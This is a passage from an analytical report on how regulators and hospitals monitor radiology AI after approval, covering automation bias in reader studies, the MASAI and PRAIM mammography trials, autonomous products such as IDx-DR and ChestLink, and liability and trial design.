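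In September 2026 the FDA funded some of the groundwork for detecting a decline. It awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports, and to test it on one million exams, according to Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*. If the jury compares AI drafts with reports that radiologists wrote after seeing those drafts, it will miss errors that appear in both.

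The agency has also hired the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI to help develop a way to track AI devices across hospitals and over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that when ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the work in November, he was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December. In August, ECRI (2026) had announced that its network for reporting device problems was now accepting reports of AI errors. That network will probably collect more detail than MAUDE, but it too depends on someone noticing an error.

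The EU's MDR requires more than the US rules do, at least on paper. Makers must have a plan for actively collecting data on each device's performance throughout its life. They must update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. The MDR's definition of an incident includes a deterioration in performance, and makers must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk, even if none is serious by itself. These reporting rules cover a gradual decline much better than the US rules do.

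The EU rules still depend on the maker having the data needed to detect a decline. The hospital holds the images, final diagnoses and patient outcomes, which privacy law and incompatible systems make hard to share. Without the diagnoses, a maker can count how often its software flags an image but can't calculate sensitivity. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose that developers track drift and that the organisations using the software check how safely it works in practice, but they acknowledge that isolated data may limit monitoring across organisations.

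### What a working system would need

A working system would run low-effort checks all the time and add a smaller amount of labor-intensive checking. The software would record the scanner, its own version and its output for every scan. PACS-AI already keeps records of this kind. A daily check of the images and outputs would detect sudden failures, such as when a scanner upgrade makes the software flag twice as many patients. Each month, experts would reread a random sample of scans without seeing the software's answer, and they would reread more after an alarm. For cancers, the hospital would also link its scans to later diagnoses, including those made elsewhere.

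The system also needs rules for what to do when a decline is detected. Schabacker wants hospitals to settle, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to intervene and who decides when suspended software is safe to use again. On PACS-AI, if a model's results get too much worse for some group of patients, the model goes back to running silently. If that doesn't solve the problem, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

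Even this system would be too slow for some products. It could detect a moderate decline within months when the finding is common and doctors can soon confirm it, as with a bleed on a head CT. For breast cancer screening, detection would often take years, so the case for accepting less evidence before sale is much weaker there.

Hugh Harvey, one of Larson's co-authors on the 2020 proposal for independent testing, writes in *Sharp focus* (2026) that in 2026 Britain, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight to the period after authorisation. He argues that this will benefit patients only if someone properly enforces and funds the monitoring. The expert rereading would take a modest amount of time at one hospital, about eight hours a month for a radiologist rereading 100 scans at five minutes each. But the hospital would have to repeat this for every product it uses, and US hospitals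 receive no dedicated payment for it.

Makers are better placed to pay because they can spread the cost over all their customers, and they benefit most from a shorter review before sale. They shouldn't run the checks alone, because a company that finds a decline in its own product may lose sales. It would be fairer for makers to pay fees to an independent registry, which would then pay hospitals for their data and staff time. Public money could cover the links to cancer registries, since those links would serve every product.

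Makers would still need a reason to pay. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. The FDA would have to base each deadline on how common the disease is and how long diagnoses take to confirm, because a small company selling mammography software might need several years to collect enough cancer cases.

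## Do doctors catch the software's errors?

Monitoring can take years to reveal that breast screening software is performing worse, and until then the main protection is the doctor who also reads the images. Regulators count on this, and the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI treats software that acts alone as riskier.

Suppose software misses 10 cancers out of 100, and a radiologist would normally find seven of those ten. Only three should get past both, provided the radiologist searches just as carefully after the software has found nothing. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that people and AI will catch each other's errors.

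### Computer-aided mammography

The FDA approved ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CADe) program, in 1998 after promising results on sets of selected mammograms. Few clinics used CADe until Medicare raised its payment for it in 2002. Radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 for 74% of those in the Medicare population. CADe cost more than $400 million a year, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

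Results from ordinary clinics were much worse than the early studies suggested. At seven US facilities that adopted ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could have been due to chance. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found that slightly more women were called back for further tests, with no change in sensitivity.

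Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CADe and 129,807 that they read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. The researchers urge caution about that result because it comes from a subgroup. But it is consistent with an earlier reader study, in which radiologists were less likely to act on some visible lesions if the software hadn't marked them.

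The early laboratory studies mainly measured whether the software marked cancers, which it often did. They could not show whether a radiologist would pick out the useful mark among the others. Even on the most optimistic estimate, CADe would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

In some clinical studies, radiologists recorded an opinion without the software, then looked at its marks and recorded a second opinion. This design can show what the marks add to a careful reading, but not whether radiologists read less carefully when they expect help, because they have to record an opinion before they see the marks.

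CADe's measured benefit also depends on what it is compared with. A British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using CADe with two readers, the normal practice in Britain. One reader with the software found 87.2% of the cancers and two readers found 87.7%, though the software led to more recalls. So CADe could be a tolerable substitute for a second reader in Britain without measurably helping single readers in American clinics.

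Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, wanted Congress to end Medicare's payments for CADe. In a commentary reported by MDedge, he also argued that society should not invest heavily in new medical technology until large studies prove that it works in practice. This history is a good reason not to rely on laboratory studies to show that a product will help patients, though it is weak evidence against today's products, which are far more accurate than ImageChecker was.

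### What happens when the software is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

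| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists graded most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't translate directly into missed cancers, since a wrong grade may be off by only one step. The study also compared good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the study didn't use a real AI system and that its results can't be applied directly to clinical practice.

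An experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026, avoided two of these problems. It used a commercial product, and the same 10 readers read the same 60 mammograms first without it and then, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also settled on those cases slightly less often and for slightly less time. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment and gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

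On mammograms of healthy women that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it, whereas automation bias would predict a fall. The software shows a score from 0 to 100 next to each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the software, but only two did after seeing its marks, which scored 35% at most.

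In the example of 100 cancers, a fall from 71% to 39% would mean the radiologist catches about four of the software's ten misses instead of seven. Radiologists using the software would still catch more cancers overall if it raised their sensitivity on the other 90 by about four percentage points. But the software in the experiment missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set. At that rate, sensitivity on the remaining cancers would have to rise by about 17 points to make up for the loss. The result of a reader study therefore depends heavily on how many software errors its designers include.

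Other reader studies have been more favourable. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. The study involved 12 radiologists and 150 cases, half with cancer, according to Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that a reading list with a high share of cancers subconsciously changes how readily radiologists flag a case.

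The bias also appears when doctors read brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 scans. When the software raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers didn't change. Each group had only 30 such readings. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

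### Who benefits from the software

The largest experiment suggests that experience doesn't reliably protect doctors from the software's errors, so a regulator couldn't solve the problem by restricting a product to senior radiologists. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference value on a scale of 0 to 100.

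Across all the findings, the effect of AI on individual radiologists' average errors ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Without AI, their average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects were modest but not trivial. Years of experience, training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit.

Weak radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI than strong ones either. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. Using the same cases for both would have made weak radiologists appear to gain more, because someone who has bad luck on a set of cases will usually do better on a second reading, with or without help.

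The accuracy of the AI mattered more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the reference value, the radiologists' error shrank by an average of 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points out, their error grew by 17. Such large mistakes were very rare, but the radiologists often failed to recognise them. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size, whereas in Nottingham the software's misses caused the harm. A regulator therefore can't assume that doctors will always catch the same type of error.

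### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence in favour of doctors and software working together comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that system or to one that used ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

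*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
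| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI system passed. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The reduction in work is much clearer, since radiologists did 44% less screen reading.

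The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. The published figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI (338 versus 262), while interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. But some may have been so slow-growing that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating those does only harm. The trial hasn't yet shown how many of the extra cancers belong to each group, or whether fewer women die.

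These results already include the effects of any automation bias among the radiologists, which makes the trial much more useful than a reader study. It is strong evidence that this product, in this workflow, is safe for Swedish women who would otherwise have two readers. It shows that the combined system missed no more cancers than the old one, within the margin, but not that radiologists catch the software's errors. It is also a poor guide to the United States, where usually one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader to replace.

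### The PRAIM study

PRAIM, which used software from the Berlin company Vara, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software labelled some mammograms "normal" in the reading list. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported an adjusted detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The recall rate was about the same. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

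The radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, so the women were not randomly assigned, and the radiologists could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had to change their planned analysis and reweight the data to correct for this. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Their checks support the corrected result, but it depends on a statistical model in a way that MASAI's does not.

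More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. The study had no results yet on interval cancers. Its advantage over MASAI is its variety, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers.

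PRAIM is a rare study of how radiologists respond to software in daily work. They saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, leading to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right. The alerts couldn't influence a radiologist's own reading because they appeared only afterward. However, the software's "normal" label could affect the reading, and the researchers acknowledge that radiologists may defer to it because of automation bias. Radiologists who used the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms with the label and 67 seconds on the others, though normal mammograms may be quicker to read anyway.

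### Software that acts without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, through the De Novo route. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software determines whether the patient has more than mild diabetic eye disease and should see a specialist. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, led its trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Sensitivity was 87% and specificity 91%, against goals of 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure may be below the goal. The software produced a result for 96% of patients.

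The FDA has since cleared similar eye products from Eyenuk and AEYE Health. In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists.

Danish researchers led by Louis Plesner tested ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It flagged 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had identified about 72%. But it flagged X-rays so readily that it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 8% of all the X-rays in the study. It also wrongly cleared 10 abnormal X-rays, so about one in 13 of those it cleared was abnormal. In a clinic with healthier patients, it would clear more X-rays, and a smaller share of those would be abnormal.

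Vara's autonomous product, certified in September 2026, does the same for normal mammograms, and PRAIM gives some idea of the possible effects. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 57% of mammograms that the software labelled "normal". The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower. Radiologists in the AI group would have missed the 20 cancers they found among those mammograms, compared with the 204 that the safety net helped them find.

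This was only a simulation, and it excluded cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. A product certificate doesn't override a screening programme's rules. During PRAIM, the German programme required two radiologists to read every mammogram.

### Could autonomous software be easier to regulate?

The effect of a product that advises doctors depends on the doctors, and Yu and colleagues found it hard to predict which of them will benefit. A regulator can test autonomous software more directly because its answer is the result the patient receives. If the software finds 87% of the patients with eye disease, doctors can't change that result by ignoring its correct answers or accepting its wrong ones. The maker can also repeat the test after an update without recruiting a new group of radiologists.

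This is a good argument for a product such as IDx-DR, which answers one question and often serves patients who would otherwise have no eye examination. The main qualification is that people still affect the outcome. Someone has to take a usable photograph, and a patient with a positive result gains nothing without going to a specialist.

The argument is weaker for software that declares a whole image normal, because it has to rule out every important disease, including rare ones. Suppose one chest X-ray in 10,000 shows a rare tumour. A test on 1,529 patients would have an 86% chance of including no case of it, so the test probably couldn't show whether the software can find the tumour, even if its overall accuracy was excellent. Even IDx-DR doesn't look for other eye diseases that a specialist might notice during an examination.

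A radiologist who reads every scan may at least notice when the software starts to miss obvious findings. If nobody reads the scans it clears, the hospital has to rely on checking a sample. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 mammograms labelled "normal". At that rate, a check of 10,000 would find about two on average, so a hospital could hardly tell if the rate doubled.

The software may also need its threshold adjusted at each new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software by itself on 115,973 British mammograms. It found 54% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and had slightly lower specificity. But when the researchers ran it on new patients at 12 sites, without using its results in their care, the images or patients had changed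 enough that the software had to be recalibrated. Miscalibration is more dangerous when no doctor reads the image.

In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to hold back on autonomous imaging AI until doctors had used supervised versions more widely. Starting a new product under supervision is sensible, provided that the supervised period measures the software's own accuracy and not just its agreement with radiologists who have seen its answer.

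### Liability when doctor and software disagree

A radiologist who signs a report is normally responsible for it, whatever the software suggested. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) expect radiologists to remain accountable for AI output in 2035, even as software handles most routine scans. One of them works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging AI. They leave open what should happen when the software makes an error that the radiologist could not reasonably have caught.

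The law may also discourage radiologists from disagreeing with the software. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Following the flags is therefore legally safer for radiologists, even though regulators rely on them to overrule the wrong ones.

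With autonomous software, there may be no doctor to hold responsible. The American Medical Association says developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its errors, and the maker of IDx-DR has carried malpractice insurance. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, so injured patients can claim against the software's maker. They will still have to prove that the software was defective, and a single missed cancer doesn't prove that if the maker disclosed that the software misses 10% of cancers.

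Regulators could allow autonomous products only if the maker accepts liability and carries enough insurance. Software that advises doctors could record the radiologist's opinion before and after it gives its own answer. A court could then see whether the radiologist had changed a correct reading after seeing the software's answer, and regulators could see how often that happens.

### Testing the doctor and the software together

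In an editorial on the Nottingham experiment, the Harvard radiologists Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess called on researchers to evaluate complete diagnostic systems instead of algorithms alone. Regulators are far from requiring this. Sivakumar and colleagues found that makers had tested only 8% of FDA-authorised radiology devices with a human user.

The easiest improvement would be for makers to report doctors' accuracy in reader studies separately for cases where the software was right, where it missed disease and where it raised a false alarm, each with and without the software's help. An overall average can hide a large drop in accuracy on the few cases where the patient most needs the doctor to disagree with the software. To measure the effect on each group precisely, the study would need extra cases with software errors, but the maker could then weight the results by how often each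 error occurs in practice.

Regulators could also authorise software only for the workflow in which it was tested. If a maker has tested its software only as an aid to two radiologists, the label shouldn't allow a hospital to use it in place of one of them. The label should also specify when the doctor sees the software's findings, because an alert shown after the doctor's own reading, as in PRAIM, carries a different risk from a mark shown from the start.

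The best test for products that many hospitals will use is a randomised trial during ordinary work. It need not be as large as MASAI when the disease is common. Suppose a maker wants to show that its software raises radiologists' sensitivity for bleeds on head CT from 90% to 95%. The trial would need about 430 patients with a bleed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, or 8,600 scans in total if one in ten shows a bleed. Ten hospitals that each perform 6,000 head CTs a year could scan that many patients in under two months, with the software switched on for a random half of them. Experts who hadn't seen the software's answers would then have to establish which patients had a bleed.

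A trial in breast screening needs far more patients and years of follow-up, so a regulator might authorise a product based on a good reader study and require the trial afterwards. Fenton's objection to paying for unproven technology would still apply until the trial is finished. Medicare could address this by paying for the software only at hospitals that take part in the trial, which would also give hospitals a reason to join.
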